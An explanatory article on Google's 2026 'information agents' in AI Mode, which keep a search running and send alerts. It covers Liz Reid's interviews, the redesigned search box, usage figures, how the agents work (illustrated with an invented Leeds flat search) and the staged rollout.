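# Liz Reid on persistent autonomous search at Google

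## What did Liz Reid say, and who called it persistent autonomous search?

Persistent autonomous search is a name for a web search that keeps running after a user enters it and reports back when it finds an answer. Roger Montti of the search-marketing publication Search Engine Journal used the name in July 2026 for something that Liz Reid, the head of Google Search, had described in an interview in May. Google calls the product information agents and announced it on 19 May 2026 at I/O, its yearly developer conference. A user tells Google what to look out for, and a background process in Search watches for it and sends updates.

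Reid joined Google in 2003 as the first female engineer in its New York office, according to *Elizabeth Reid*, her profile on the company's blog. She spent 17 years on Google Maps, according to the marketing news site PPC Land (2026), and has worked on Search since 2021. She leads the engineers, product managers, designers and data scientists who build Search, and she still held that post on 30 November 2026, when Schwartz (2026) reported on her plans in *Google Search To Become Personal Knowledge Agent*. She is therefore responsible for the upcoming features she describes, and her job includes promoting them.

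### Overviews, AI Mode, agents and standing queries

An AI Overview is a summary, written by a language model, that Google shows above the ordinary results for some searches. Google launched the feature in the United States in May 2024. Tracy Alloway, a host of Bloomberg's Odd Lots podcast, had noticed that "corgi" brought up links while "what is a corgi?" brought up an Overview, and in April 2026 she asked Reid whether the question mark made the difference. Reid said it didn't, according to StationLM's *Google's Liz Reid on Who Will Own Search* (2026), a machine transcript of the episode. Google goes by what users do, and people who type only the breed's name probably want pictures and pages about the dogs more than a definition.

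AI Mode is the conversational form of Search. Users ask something, often at length, get a written answer with links, and can ask follow-ups. Google introduced it in March 2025 and opened it to all adults in the United States that May, according to the timeline in PPC Land (2026), which covered the Odd Lots interview. Users create information agents in AI Mode. The Gemini app is a separate Google product. Reid said in April that, as a rule of thumb, people take requests for information to Search or AI Mode, and take jobs like rewriting a paragraph to Gemini.

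An agent, here, is a program that takes a goal and works through the steps on its own instead of giving one reply to one prompt. "Agentic search" is search done that way. Google had been adding agentic features for about a year before I/O. In its report on the May announcement, PPC Land (2026) lists automated phone calls to local businesses in the United States to check prices and availability, which began in July 2025, and help with booking restaurants, events and appointments, which began there in November 2025. Restaurant booking reached the United Kingdom in April 2026. Each of these tasks ends once Google has the information or the booking.

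An information agent has no such natural stopping point, because it works on a standing query, which is a request that a system keeps checking against new material. With an ordinary query, the search engine returns the best answer it can find in what it has on file at that moment, then stops. If the answer doesn't exist yet, the user has to ask again later. Suppose a parent asks in February when registration opens for a summer camp that hasn't announced a date. An ordinary search turns up last year's date, or nothing useful. A standing query should produce no message until the camp publishes the date, and then just one.

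Reid told the Access podcast in March 2026 that Google had language models in Search for years but used them mostly for ranking, because they were too slow and not good enough to write for users directly. A difference of 100 milliseconds is enough to change how much people search, she said in StationLM's *What happens to Google when AI answers everything* (2026), a machine transcript of that episode. Because nobody sits waiting for a standing query, it can presumably be slower and more thorough than an ordinary search, though Reid didn't draw this conclusion herself.

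### The passage from the I/O interview

*Google's Liz Reid Discusses Persistent Autonomous Search* (Montti, 2026) transcribes a passage in which Reid talks about "agentic search" and about people who have to keep checking for something they want to know. Her examples are local events that would suit someone's children and a stock market condition that somebody might care about but that no existing tool tracks.

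These cases are hard for different reasons. News of children's events is scattered across pages from libraries, schools and sports clubs, and hardly any of it is labelled by age, so it is difficult to find the pages and recognise which ones fit. Market data is well organised, and investors have long been able to set an alert for when a share price crosses a set level, but they can't set one for a condition that the tool's makers didn't offer. In both cases the user needs to be able to describe what they want in ordinary words and have the system work out what would count as a match.

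That reading fits Google's *100 things we announced at I/O 2026* (2026), which describes agents that look for changes related to the user's "specific question" across blogs, news sites and social posts, and in Google's live data on finance, shopping and sports. The children's events would presumably have to come from the open web, while the stock-market condition could also draw on the finance data.

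Reid's term in the passage is "information agents." The phrase "persistent autonomous search" is Montti's and is not the name of a Google product. It is half right as a description, and "persistent" is the more accurate part.

Montti contrasts "transactional" search, in which one question gets one set of results, with a "persistent mode". This fairly describes the difference between an ordinary query and a standing one, but "autonomous" overstates what happens in Reid's two examples. In both, a person chooses the subject and asks the system to watch it, while the system has some freedom only over where to look and what counts as a match.

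Montti's article, published on 21 July 2026, made the interview look newer than it was. Reid was speaking at I/O, two months earlier. It is not established who interviewed her there or when the recording first came out. The interview is separate from her conversation with the AI Inside podcast on 26 June, which PPC Land covered, and from her interview with the newsletter Tech Brew some time after the conference.

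### What Montti added

Three claims in the article are Montti's, not Reid's. One is that the feature was not yet available. This was true when Reid spoke, since Google was promising information agents for "this summer", starting with subscribers to its paid AI Pro and Ultra plans. It was out of date by the time Montti published, because Google had begun the release in June.

Montti also holds that Reid's description matches a Google patent "exactly". A patent can't carry that much weight. It sets out an invention that the owner wants to protect, and companies patent plenty of things that they never build, or that they build differently. A resemblance between a patent and a few spoken sentences is a reason to read the patent, and not much more than that. (Montti also gives two dates for it, February 2026 and April 2026.)

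The boldest claim is that search had never done this before. Google Alerts, which has long emailed people when new pages match their keywords, refutes that claim as stated. Other journalists quickly noticed the resemblance. Tech Brew's *Google exec says link lists aren't going away as search transforms* calls the agents "news alert-style", and The Next Web's *Google wants Search to work while you sleep* (2026) compares them directly with Google Alerts, arguing that they aim to do much more than match keywords and send an email. It would have been easier to defend the narrower claim that Google had not before offered to keep watch for something as loosely worded as "events my children would like".

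### What Reid had said in March and April

Reid gave at least two long interviews in the months before I/O. Agents came up in both, but the word had a slightly different meaning in each.

In an Access interview published on 6 March, the journalist Alex Heath asked Reid whether agents might one day replace people as the main users of Google. Reid expected agents to do a lot of what happens on the internet, but not all of it, because people often want to hear from a source directly, without a go-between. She said a person with limited time can set ten agents going at once, so many agents will probably end up dealing with each other. The agents they discussed could belong to anyone and would visit Google or other websites on their owner's behalf. Such agents also interested people who make their living from search traffic. Marie Haynes, who writes about search, discussed the interview and predicted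 that agents will soon be more active on the web than humans. By May, Reid was talking about agents that Google itself runs inside Search.

Another part of the March interview is much closer to the May passage, though it doesn't include the word "agent". Reid told the hosts that she has three children and a job, and doesn't have an hour to plan a weekend. Without help, she repeats whatever the family did two weeks earlier. To find something better, she had started using Personal Intelligence, an optional feature that lets AI Mode draw on a user's Gmail, Photos and other Google data. "People have time to have fun," she said. "They just don't have time to plan." The town events in the May interview address much the same problem, but in March Reid still had to remember to ask every weekend, a task an information agent would take over.

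In the March and April interviews, Reid also discussed questions that people never ask. She said on Access that when a question occurs to people, they weigh whether an answer is likely to exist and whether finding it is worth the trouble, usually without noticing. She went further on Odd Lots, published on 23 April, saying that people wrongly believe they already take all their questions somewhere, such as Google, a chatbot or TikTok, when they drop a great many of them. Small children constantly ask "why" because asking takes them little effort. Adults, in her view, are just as curious but have less time and don't assume that everything has an answer. She argued that AI makes asking easier, so people ask more.

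Google told investors in 2025 that AI Overviews were bringing in more than 10% additional queries for the kinds of searches where they appear. PPC Land (2026) sets this figure beside Reid's argument in its report on the March interview. The figure comes from Google itself and shows only that people search more. They could be asking questions they used to drop, or they could be rephrasing, following up, or checking an answer they don't trust. Reid's explanation is plausible, and most people can probably confirm it from their own habits, but the figure doesn't distinguish it from the others.

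In April, Reid described only the effort of asking a question once. Information agents extend the argument to questions whose answers don't exist yet. These take more effort because the person has to ask them repeatedly, and most attempts find nothing. If people drop questions that take too much effort, these should be among the first to go. On this view, the people who "keep checking" in the May interview are just the stubborn ones, and more people gave up after the first try or never started.

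Reid also said in April that one of Google's main tests of a change to Search is whether people come back more often. She called it a high bar to get somebody to take the phone out of their pocket an extra time. Frequent visits from someone who checks every few days for children's events would count as success on that test, but Reid wants to get rid of that repeated checking. A good information agent would replace those visits with a few alerts, so a rise or fall in visits would be weak evidence of whether the agent had helped.

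Reid gave no hint on Odd Lots that such a product was less than four weeks away. When co-host Joe Weisenthal asked whether Google would always have one box for Search and another for Gemini, she said twice that she didn't know. She suggested that in five years a third product might replace them all: "You have your personal agent. You don't talk to any products." In March, she had also wondered aloud whether agents would mean the right product was neither Search nor Gemini. Search Engine Roundtable's *Liz Reid Of Google Interviewed By Bloomberg On Google Search & AI* (2026), a short notice by someone who had watched the whole April interview, expresses doubt that there was anything new in it.

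Reid was more definite after I/O. When Tech Brew asked where Search was heading in the long run, she named agents as one of the main directions. She said that people enjoy some of the work of searching and find the rest toil, and that agents should take over the toil. Which tasks count as toil will depend on the person. Many investors like watching the market and would not want an agent to do it for them, but it is harder to imagine a parent who likes refreshing the town's events page.

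## What changed in Google's search box in May 2026?

On 19 May 2026, the day it announced information agents, Google began to release a search box meant for longer requests. A parent who wants an agent to watch the town's events page, for example, has to explain which events would suit the children, and that usually takes more than three keywords. The box grows as the user types, accepts pictures and files as well as text, and offers help with wording the whole question. Google also joined AI Overviews to AI Mode, so a user can ask a follow-up question under a summary and continue in conversation. Someone who types a few words and presses Enter still gets a page of results with links.

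At a press briefing the day before, Reid called the change the biggest upgrade to the search box since its debut over 25 years ago, VentureBeat reported. Search Engine Roundtable had spotted Google testing variations of the box over the previous year, including one that expanded. The release covered every country and language where Google offered AI Mode.

### What the box does

The old box was a single line. People could type long questions into it, but VentureBeat argues that its size encouraged them to keep to two or three keywords. The new box expands as the text gets longer.

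Users can also add images, videos, PDFs and other files, and tabs open in Chrome. Google calls a query that combines text with any of these multimodal. A shopper with two tents open in separate tabs could attach both and ask which one packs smaller, without copying anything from the pages. AI Mode already accepted some of these inputs, but people had to open it first. 9to5Google's *Google gets 'intelligent' Search box redesign, information agents, mini apps, & more* (2026) describes a "plus" menu for pictures and documents, and shortcuts under the text for AI Mode, talking to Search aloud and making images.

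While the user types, Google suggests ways to fill out the question. Ordinary autocomplete predicts the next few words, largely from other people's searches. In *A new era for AI Search*, its 19 May announcement, Google promised suggestions that "go beyond autocomplete" and help people formulate their questions. VentureBeat sees this as coaching people towards the detailed questions that AI Mode handles best. Such coaching could help somebody who forgot to mention a budget, but it could also lead people to ask something a little different from what they had in mind. The announcement doesn't explain how Google chooses the suggestions.

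The other change is on the results page. A user who reads an AI Overview can move into AI Mode by typing a follow-up question there or tapping "Show more". AI Mode keeps the earlier question as context, so the user can ask "what about for a beginner?" without repeating it. Google launched this worldwide on 19 May, on phones and computers. Before that, people more or less had to choose in advance between a results page and a conversation.

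Reid told the briefing that most people don't want to make that decision. Some keen users seek out AI Mode, she said, but the new box is an upgrade of the traditional one, so it leads to "main search rather than AI mode". This applies only to typed queries. Robby Stein, Google's vice president of product for Search, told The Verge that attaching a document, photo, video or tab takes the user straight into AI Mode, according to techyes' *Google search ai update io 2026* (2026), a repost of The Verge's report. Users who add a photo may therefore enter AI Mode without noticing.

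Google also said people would still get a range of results, "just like you do today". Typing a few words and getting a list of links still works, so VentureBeat overstated the change when it said Google was about to "formally retire" that pattern. But Google didn't promise how far down the page the links would be. Stein said a question in natural language will "reliably" bring up an AI Overview, which sits above the links. So people who accept the invitation to write in full sentences will see a summary first more often than people who stick to keywords.

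### A day hike, in keywords and in full

*What I Learned at Google's Big Tech Conference* (Baig, 2026) gives an example of the kind of query the box is for. The user asks for an itinerary for a nearby day hike with great views, "dog-friendly trails and a lunch spot with convenient parking".

In keywords, this might be "dog friendly hikes near me", which covers the dog and the location but leaves out the views, lunch and parking. Google returns some pages about trails. The user opens a few, rules out the trails with dull scenery, picks one, searches again for cafés near its start, and checks a map for parking.

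The user can type all of it into the new box and reread it before pressing Enter. The results page should then show an AI Overview with a proposed plan, followed by ordinary links. If the user asks which trail would be best in the rain, the conversation moves into AI Mode, which can still use the details about the dog, the lunch and the parking.

Google now does much of the work that the person used to do, but some of it is harder to hand over. Some web page probably lists whether a trail allows dogs, but "great views" is an opinion, and "convenient" depends on who is walking. Even a long query can leave out an important condition. This one doesn't mention whether the lunch spot has to let the dog in. A friend would assume so, but the user would be wise to check whether the results account for it.

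Baig's other example combines two questions in one query. Someone who wants to learn pottery asks whether wheel throwing or hand building is easier to learn, and which nearby classes meet on Tuesday nights or at weekends. Search can answer the first question once. The second suits a standing query, because there may be no good class this week and a very good one next month.

### Why longer questions matter for standing queries

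A system can keep watch only for conditions that the user has managed to state, and leaving one out causes far more trouble when the request keeps running. In Google's example of an information agent, a flat hunter does a "brain dump" of every requirement and then waits for notifications. Suppose the flat hunter had written only "two-bedroom flat in Leeds". That would be fine as an ordinary search, because a person scrolling through listings can skip each one without parking in a second or so. As a standing query, it could produce several unwanted alerts a day until the user gave up and turned them off.

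A longer box makes it easier to include the rent, the cat, the moving date and the need for a lift. Suggestions also make this easier if they remind people of things they forgot. Attachments may help with wishes that are hard to put into words, since showing a picture of the right sort of chair is easier than describing one.

Google could have launched information agents without changing the main search box, because people create them in AI Mode, which accepted long requests well before May. The new box probably matters more for its effect on habits. Most people have spent years cutting their questions down to a few words, and someone who gets used to writing full requests for ordinary searches will write better ones for an agent.

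More room in the search box doesn't help with everything, either. Many people can't say what they want in a flat until they walk into it. Someone who writes "no more than £1,200 a month" may never hear about a flat that suits them at £1,210, though they would have looked at it if they had been browsing.

### How many people use it, and for what

Google reported on 19 May that AI Mode had more than one billion monthly users, a year after its debut. That figure counts a person who tried AI Mode once in a month the same as one who used it every hour. The main earlier figure, from Search Engine Journal's *Google Q3 Report*, is 75 million daily users in the third quarter of 2025. The two figures can't be compared to get a growth rate, because a daily count is always smaller than a monthly one.

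Google also said in May that AI Mode queries had more than doubled every quarter since launch. Four doublings make a sixteenfold rise, but Google didn't give the starting number of queries. Some of the growth came from people getting access, since Google was expanding AI Mode to new places throughout that period. PPC Land noted that Google added more than 40 countries in October 2025 alone.

A US figure avoids that problem, because AI Mode had been open to all adults in the country since May 2025. In Google's *Q4 earnings call* for 2025, chief executive Sundar Pichai said that daily AI Mode queries per user in the US had doubled since launch. This is better evidence that people with AI Mode find more uses for it, though the average would also rise if people who disliked it left and the enthusiasts stayed.

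On the same call, Pichai said that AI Mode queries were three times as long as traditional ones. This fits what Reid told NPR in May, in a report carried by the Boston station GBH, that people have begun to use longer, more natural language and are "asking the question that they really have". But people with complicated questions are more likely to choose AI Mode, so the figure doesn't show that anyone's questions have changed. Length is also a poor measure of detail, since a phrase like "can you recommend some" makes a query four words longer without adding any conditions.

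Pichai gave the same ratio in October 2026, five months after the redesign, according to Kanchwala's *'Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search'*. If the new box had made people write more, one might have expected the ratio to change. It could have stayed the same because the box made little difference, or because ordinary queries, which go through the same box, got longer too. Google could settle this by publishing average lengths for both kinds of query.

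The share of AI Mode queries that use something other than typed text rose from nearly one in six on the earlier call to one in five in October. The October figure covers voice, images and documents, but only voice and images were mentioned on the earlier call, so part of the increase may come from the wider definition.

Google said in May that overall search queries had reached a record in the previous quarter. In October, Pichai told investors that year-on-year query growth was the highest in five years, and he attributed this to AI. AI probably contributed, but in July, Pichai (2026), in *Q2 2026 earnings call*, had also reported record Search usage during the football World Cup, which ran into the quarter he described in October. He also said in July that AI Mode adds to total queries instead of just shifting existing ones. To show that, Google would have to compare similar people with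 and without AI Mode. It has presumably done so, but Pichai gave no such comparison.

Now that Google has joined AI Overviews and AI Mode, later figures for AI Mode users will be harder to interpret. In May, most of the billion users had probably gone to AI Mode on purpose. Since then, anyone who taps "Show more" under an Overview is taken there too, so a rise in users could come from people who only wanted to read the rest of a summary.

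### Complaints that nobody asked for this

Some of the coverage was hostile. Engadget's *Google shoves more AI into Search* (2026) told readers to kiss the classic Google Search goodbye. In *AI Mode has been a revelation, our biggest upgrade to Search ever*, a PC Gamer writer admitted to using a browser extension that hides AI Overviews. The article takes its title from Pichai, who also said that people "love" AI Mode and that those who use the AI features search more.

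Pichai's reply is only partly convincing. Google reported more than 2.5 billion monthly users for AI Overviews, but these appear whether or not people want them, so the number is weak evidence of how many people like them. AI Mode's billion users are better evidence, since people had more choice about using it. The evidence for the critics is also limited, because a writer with an extension is only one person and we can't tell from the complaints how many people agree.

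Reid answered that people don't want only AI or only the web: "They want a mix of both." That may well be right for most people, but everybody gets the same redesigned box, including those who want only the web. NPR could only point them to tips circulating online for avoiding some of the AI functions.

NPR also spoke to two critics who worry more about control than consent. Carolina Milanesi, a technology analyst, said that people feel in charge when they choose from a page of answers, and that this will be less true from now on. If someone tells Google to find a pair of Jordans, they can't be sure whether the AI picked the best shop for them or one that had paid. Sarah T. Roberts, who directs the Center for Critical Internet Inquiry at UCLA, pointed out that Google's ranking has always been inscrutable to users, and she expects AI to make it more so. She also mentioned the AI answers that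 recommended putting glue on pizza and eating rocks.

Milanesi's worry applies to the day hike. A person who opened six pages about trails knows roughly what they rejected and why, while a person who receives a finished plan doesn't, unless they go through the links afterwards. Reid also acknowledged a commercial interest. She told NPR that when people write naturally, they reveal when they switch from researching to buying, and Google can then show them better ads. This gives Google a reason to want longer questions whether or not they lead to better answers, though it doesn't make the box worse for users.

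### What Google has changed since

In May, AI Mode's default model was Gemini 3.5 Flash, which Google had introduced the same day. Google said that it produced text four times as fast as comparable leading models, which matters because people notice small delays in search. Paying subscribers then got newer models before anyone else. Gemini 3.7 Flash came in August, for searches in English (Schwartz, 2026, *Gemini 3.7 Flash rolling out in Google Search*). Gemini 3.8 Flash followed on 2 September (Southern, 2026, *Google Adds Gemini 3.8 Flash To AI Mode*), and the larger Gemini 4 Argon in October (Southern, 2026, *Google Adds Gemini 4 Argon To AI Mode*).

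Gemini 4 Hydrogen was the default model in AI Mode for everyone else by 12 November. Southern (2026), in *Google Makes Gemini 4 Hydrogen The Default Model In AI Mode*, reported that Google also uses Hydrogen for the hardest questions in AI Overviews. The improvements Google promised suit the longer search box. Sood (2026), in *Google brings Gemini 4 Hydrogen to Search with smarter answers*, lists a better understanding of complicated questions, several requests at once and typing errors, and information from a wider range of websites.

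Google also kept changing the search box itself. Gangwar (2026), in *Google is rolling out a redesigned search bar in the Google app*, described a slimmer search bar that Google began adding to its phone app in October, with a plus icon for adding files, making images or switching the AI Mode model. In early November, Google briefly seemed to be pulling back from AI Mode. Some users found no AI Mode button on the homepage, and then no AI Mode tab on the results page and no box for follow-up questions under the Overview. Schwartz (2026), in *Google Testing Dropping AI Mode Again*, reported a suspicion that Google was testing whether it would make more money without them, because ads in AI Mode earn less than ads in traditional search.

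The quarterly results give the suspicion some support. Search revenue growth slowed from 17% in the second quarter to 12% in the third (Xinhua, *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income*, 2026), even as the number of queries grew faster. But Google constantly runs tests like this, and Schwartz, who couldn't reproduce the missing features, offered that as the other explanation.

Within a week Google had moved further toward AI. On 19 November it announced a new desktop homepage for all countries, with a sidebar for returning to recent AI searches. *Google's homepage is losing its iconic 'Google Search' button* (Mehta, 2026) reports that Google is also phasing out the "Google Search" button and adding buttons for making images, uploading files and brainstorming. Pressing Enter still brings up regular results, and "I'm Feeling Lucky" remains. Stein said the sidebar had "made a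 big difference" in testing to how well people made progress, but gave no numbers. *Google's latest home page redesign makes Gemini even more prominent* (Dent, 2026) notes that Google was going ahead despite complaints from users and its own employees.

On 25 November, Google turned the homepage's AI Mode button into a switch between ordinary Search and AI Mode. Schwartz (2026), in *Google Search AI Mode Toggle Seems Pivot Like*, compared it to a feature Yahoo had announced earlier that month. Reid had said in May that most people don't want to think about which of the two they are using, but the switch again presents them with that choice.

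## How does an information agent turn a request into an alert?

A user creates an information agent by adding a phrase such as "keep me updated" to a search in AI Mode. Google's software breaks the request into parts, plans how to watch for them, and then repeatedly checks the web and Google's own data. When it finds a change that fits the request, it writes a message with links and notifies the user in the Google app.

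Google has described these steps only in short posts. The most detailed is one on X from its official account, which gihyo.jp (2026), a Japanese technology site, summarised in its report on I/O. According to that summary, the agent breaks down the question and makes a plan, works out what would count as a change and which tools it needs, and then sends an update with links to the web. The summary gives the order of the steps but very little detail on how each one works. PPC Land (2026) noted in June that Google had published no technical details of how the system handles requests on a large scale.

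Google's fullest example is the flat hunter's "brain dump", but it didn't give a city, a rent or a sample alert. Suppose the flat hunter types, "Keep me updated on two-bedroom flats to rent in Leeds for up to £1,200 a month, with a lift, where I can keep a cat, free by 1 February." Leeds, the cat and everything that happens to this request from here on are invented for illustration.

### Making the request

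Google's *Catch up on 12 major I/O 2026 moments* (2026) tells users to add "keep me updated" to a search. When the first subscribers got access in June, Li's *Google AI Mode starts rolling out Search agents* (2026) listed two phrases that work, "keep me updated on" and "alert me when".

In everyday English, "keep me updated on" suits a subject with no obvious end, such as the plans for a new tram line, where nearly any development might be worth a message. "Alert me when" suits a single event, such as film tickets going on sale. Android Authority's *Google's AI Mode can now keep track of information for you* (2026) mentions film tickets as one use. Google hasn't said whether its software treats the two phrases differently. The Leeds request falls somewhere in between, because the flat hunter wants to hear about every suitable flat, but only until they sign a lease.

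Google's other main example leaves more for the software to fill in. The user asks for an update when "any of my favorite athletes announce sneaker collabs", without naming the athletes. The system would have to ask who they are, work it out from the user's past activity, or guess, and Google hasn't said which. The Leeds request is easier in this respect because someone who knew nothing about the user could start searching from it.

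Since late September, users haven't always had to think of the request themselves. Google's Robby Stein said that AI Mode will also "suggest tasks when you're searching" (Schwartz, 2026, *Google Rolls Out Monitoring Capabilities In AI Mode To All*). Someone who looks up a sold-out pair of boots might see an offer to watch for them. That should help the many people who don't know the trigger phrases. But a suggested request could be vaguer than one the user would have written, because people who search for boots often don't mention their size.

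### Breaking it down

Ordinary AI Mode already uses a technique that Google's help page calls "query fan-out." It divides a question into subtopics, searches for all of them at once in several data sources, and combines the results into one response. The first step of an information agent sounds very similar, though Google hasn't confirmed that it is the same technique.

For the Leeds request, one search might look for new two-bedroom flats, another might look up the pet rules in particular buildings, and a third might check whether those buildings have lifts. The rent and number of bedrooms are much easier to find because nearly every listing includes them. The lift may be mentioned only on the developer's website, and many listings don't mention cats.

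The system then has to define what counts as a change. A standing query looks for new matches, so it needs a baseline to compare them with. If there are nine suitable flats in Leeds on the first evening, a good agent might show the user those nine and then send nothing until a tenth appears.

The flat hunter would want to know if a landlord cut the rent on an old listing from £1,250 to £1,200, even though the listing isn't new. If a letting agent copies one of the nine flats to a second website, the new page doesn't advertise a new flat. To handle both cases, the system has to keep a record of what it has already found and sent. Google hasn't described such a record, but it is hard to see how an agent could "monitor for changes" without one.

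The plan also covers tools, which Google's posts don't name. The Leeds agent presumably needs a way to search the web and read listings. Reid also used her stock-market alert example at the I/O keynote, where she said the agent would work from real-time data, according to askhoma.pages.dev's *Google Search Goes Agentic*, a copy of a press report. For this alert, the main tool would be a live feed of prices, and checking the condition might be simple arithmetic.

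None of these posts mentions a step where the user sees the plan and approves it. Such a step would be useful for the Leeds request. If the software turned "where I can keep a cat" into a search for listings containing the words "pets allowed", the flat hunter would never hear about flats listed as "pets considered" and would have no reason to suspect that any were missing.

### What the agent watches

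In May, Google promised that agents would look across "everything on the web", as well as its own live data on finance, shopping and sports. In September, Stein gave a slightly different list: websites, forums and social posts, Google's real-time data sources, and the Shopping Graph, which has more than 60 billion products. It isn't clear that Google had added any sources by then, since forums are part of the web and the Shopping Graph probably supplied the shopping data all along.

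The Shopping Graph is Google's database of things for sale. Each entry has details such as reviews, prices, colours and availability, according to Google's *Shop with AI Mode*, an older post written when the database held 50 billion listings. These details make it a good source for a standing query about a product. The price is stored as a number, so the system can compare today's price with yesterday's and check whether it has dropped below £80. The finance and sports data are presumably just as structured.

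Web pages take more work. A blogger might write that a café "finally opens its doors next Thursday", and the system has to identify the café, work out the date, and recognise this as an answer to a request for new places to eat. Social posts can be harder still, because they are short and often assume the reader already knows what they are about. But the agent needs them for Google's own example, a new shoe from an athlete, because the athlete is likely to announce it there first.

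Google doesn't include rental homes in any of its lists of live data, so the Leeds agent would depend on the open web, mostly property sites and local letting agents' websites. "Everything on the web" can only mean everything Google can read. If a landlord offers a flat only in a private Facebook group, the agent will presumably never find it, however well the flat hunter describes what they want.

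Google hasn't said how the information agent chooses between sources either. If a letting agent's site lists a flat's rent as £1,200 and a property portal lists it as £1,250, the information agent could report one figure, report both, or send nothing. PPC Land found no public account of how much weight each kind of source gets or what a page needs to appear in an update.

### How often it checks

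Google's wording suggests that information agents check constantly. It says they work "24/7" and "continuously scan", and Stein promised updates "the moment new info is available", according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Expands AI Mode With Information Agents*. None of these phrases includes an interval. Li pointed out that two Gemini app features run at set intervals, and thought faster updates would be the main advantage of information agents, at least "on paper".

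Google can't check the whole web all the time, so it must limit the work. It could rerun each request on a timer. At one check every 15 minutes, a million requests would need 96 million checks a day, nearly all of which would find nothing. Or it could compare each new or changed page it picks up with the stored requests, and use a language model only when there seems to be a match. This would save a lot of work if most requests wait weeks for an answer.

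Google hasn't said whether it does either of these or a mixture. PPC Land argued that a model running constantly for millions of standing queries has to be cheap, which it thought fitted Google's choice of Gemini 3.5 Flash for AI Mode in May.

The agent can't report something before Google has found it, however often the agent checks. If a letting agency lists a flat in Leeds, Google might visit the page a few minutes later or not until the next day, and only then can the agent compare the flat with the request. The flat could be gone by then, though the same delay would hardly matter to someone who wants to hear about new restaurants.

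In its older post on shopping, Google said that it refreshed more than 2 billion of its 50 billion listings every hour. If it worked through them in turn, each listing would wait about 25 hours between refreshes. Google may have become faster since, but it almost certainly checks popular products much more often than obscure ones, so "the moment new info is available" is probably more accurate for a famous brand of trainers than for a lamp from a small shop.

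### The update and the notification

When the system finds something new, it interprets the material and judges whether it satisfies the original request, according to PPC Land. Suppose a user with a cat wants a flat in Leeds with a lift, and one comes up at £1,150 a month, free from 20 January. The listing says "pets considered" and doesn't mention a lift. A strict system would reject the flat because two of the conditions are uncertain. A more flexible one would look for the building's website, confirm that there is a lift, and send the flat with a warning that the cat may not be allowed. Google hasn't published the rule it uses or said how likely a match has to be before the system sends an alert.

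Google calls the result a "synthesized update", which presumably means that the model combines what it found in several places into one message, whereas a simpler service would send a list of pages. For the flat hunter, it might read: "A two-bedroom flat near Leeds Dock has come up at £1,150 a month, free from 20 January. The building has a lift. The landlord will consider pets, so ask about your cat before booking a viewing." Links to the listing and the building's website would appear below. The flat hunter should open both, because the model could have found the website of a different building with a similar name.

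In May, Google also said that updates would come "with the ability to take action", but didn't explain the phrase. For a flat search, this could be as simple as a link to arrange a viewing. Google has separate features for bookings and purchases, and hasn't said how closely the agents' updates connect with them.

The update arrives as a notification. The Next Web reported in May that agents would use push notifications, which appear on a phone even when the app is closed. In September, Schwartz described alerts that come through the Google app. People who use Google only in a web browser might therefore have to install the app, and would presumably have to allow notifications.

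If five suitable flats appear in Leeds on the same morning, Stein's phrase "the moment new info is available" suggests five separate notifications, while Google's promise of a "comprehensive update" suggests one message that compares them. An agent can't do both, since it has to wait for the other listings before it can compare them. Someone looking for a flat would probably prefer immediate alerts, while someone following the tram plans would probably prefer a weekly summary. It would make sense for Google to let users choose, but it hasn't mentioned such a setting.

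### Changing or stopping the request

Google said in May that users would be able to "create, customize and manage" their agents. A side panel in AI Mode lists the active ones. Google doesn't explain in its short posts how to change a request once it is running. A flat hunter who can't find anything for £1,200 might be able to return to the conversation and write "make it £1,250". If it's unclear whether this changed the standing query, the safest course is to stop the old agent and start a new one.

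Some requests need an expiry date more than others. An agent that waits for tickets to go on sale is finished after one alert, and the software could detect that by itself. The Leeds flat hunter, however, will probably sign a lease on a letting agent's website or on paper, and Google gets no signal that the search is over. Without an expiry date, the agent would keep recommending flats after the user had moved. Google hasn't said whether agents expire.

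### What Google has not published

Over the summer, Google's help pages were no more detailed than its posts. In late June, two weeks after the first release, the AI Mode page explained query fan-out and how to delete past searches but didn't mention information agents. By 25 August, Google's list of Search help articles included ones on connecting grocery apps and on notebooks in AI Mode, but no title mentioned information agents or monitoring. The closest was "Create an alert", the help page for the much older Google Alerts. Google released information agents to everyone a month later, so it may have added an article since.

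Google said that users can run several agents at once, but didn't give a maximum. It publishes usage limits for its paid plans in the Gemini app and in Antigravity, its tool for programmers, where the $100 AI Ultra plan introduced at I/O allows five times as much use as AI Pro. Google didn't say that these limits apply to Search. There is presumably some limit, because every extra agent costs Google money even if it never finds anything.

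Google's announcements also didn't include error rates, either for how often an agent sends a false alert or for how often it misses something it should have reported. The help page has only a general warning that AI Mode "may misinterpret web content or miss context". It also says that AI Mode sometimes shows a set of links instead of an answer when Google isn't confident enough in the answer. An information agent could similarly send the bare listing when it isn't sure about the cat, but Google hasn't said that it does.

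The posts also don't name the model the agents run on. Which model they use matters more for a standing query than for an ordinary one, because the request stays in place while Google changes the software that reads it. If agents use AI Mode's default model, a request written in June first went to Gemini 3.5 Flash and now goes to Gemini 4 Hydrogen. The newer model is probably better at judging whether a flat fits. But it might also be stricter or looser about "pets considered", and the flat hunter would see only that alerts had become rarer or more frequent.

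### From Ultra subscribers to everyone

Google released the agents in stages over about four months. The prices here are what Google charged in the United States in June.

| Date in 2026 | Who could use information agents | Price per month |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 19 May | Nobody yet (Google announced them) | |
| 12 June | AI Ultra subscribers | $99.99 or $199.99 |
| Between 12 June and 28 September | AI Pro subscribers as well | $19.99 |
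| From 28 September | Everyone with AI Mode | Free |

Google said in May that Pro and Ultra subscribers would get the agents first, but the June release was only for Ultra subscribers. Search Engine Journal noted that Stein gave no date for Pro. The Next Web had expected the agents to start with subscribers in the United States, but Stein's post, quoted by Search Engine Roundtable, said the release covered "all AI Mode languages & markets". That included more than 200 countries and territories, according to PPC Land.

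PPC Land called the first group a sliver of AI Mode's users, which must be right, since the Ultra plan costs $99.99 a month. Few people can have subscribed for the agents alone, because the plan also includes YouTube Premium, at least 20 terabytes of storage and higher limits on Google's other AI tools. Google's cheapest AI plan, AI Plus at $4.99, didn't include information agents.

It isn't clear exactly when Pro subscribers got access, but they had it by 28 September, when Stein wrote that "our Ultra and Pro subs" had been using the feature. Google's *The latest AI news we announced in July 2026* (2026) mentions connecting other apps to Search but not Pro subscribers getting information agents. This makes a July release a little less likely, though these monthly lists include only some of Google's news.

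In June, Search Engine Journal pointed out that Google hadn't said whether people who don't pay would ever get the agents. Google began releasing the agents to them 15 weeks later, on 28 September. The release was gradual, so Schwartz warned readers that they might not see the feature in the Google app straight away. Since then, the subscription prices have mattered much less for anyone who wants only a few standing queries. Stein's announcement didn't cover whether paying subscribers get more agents or more frequent checks.

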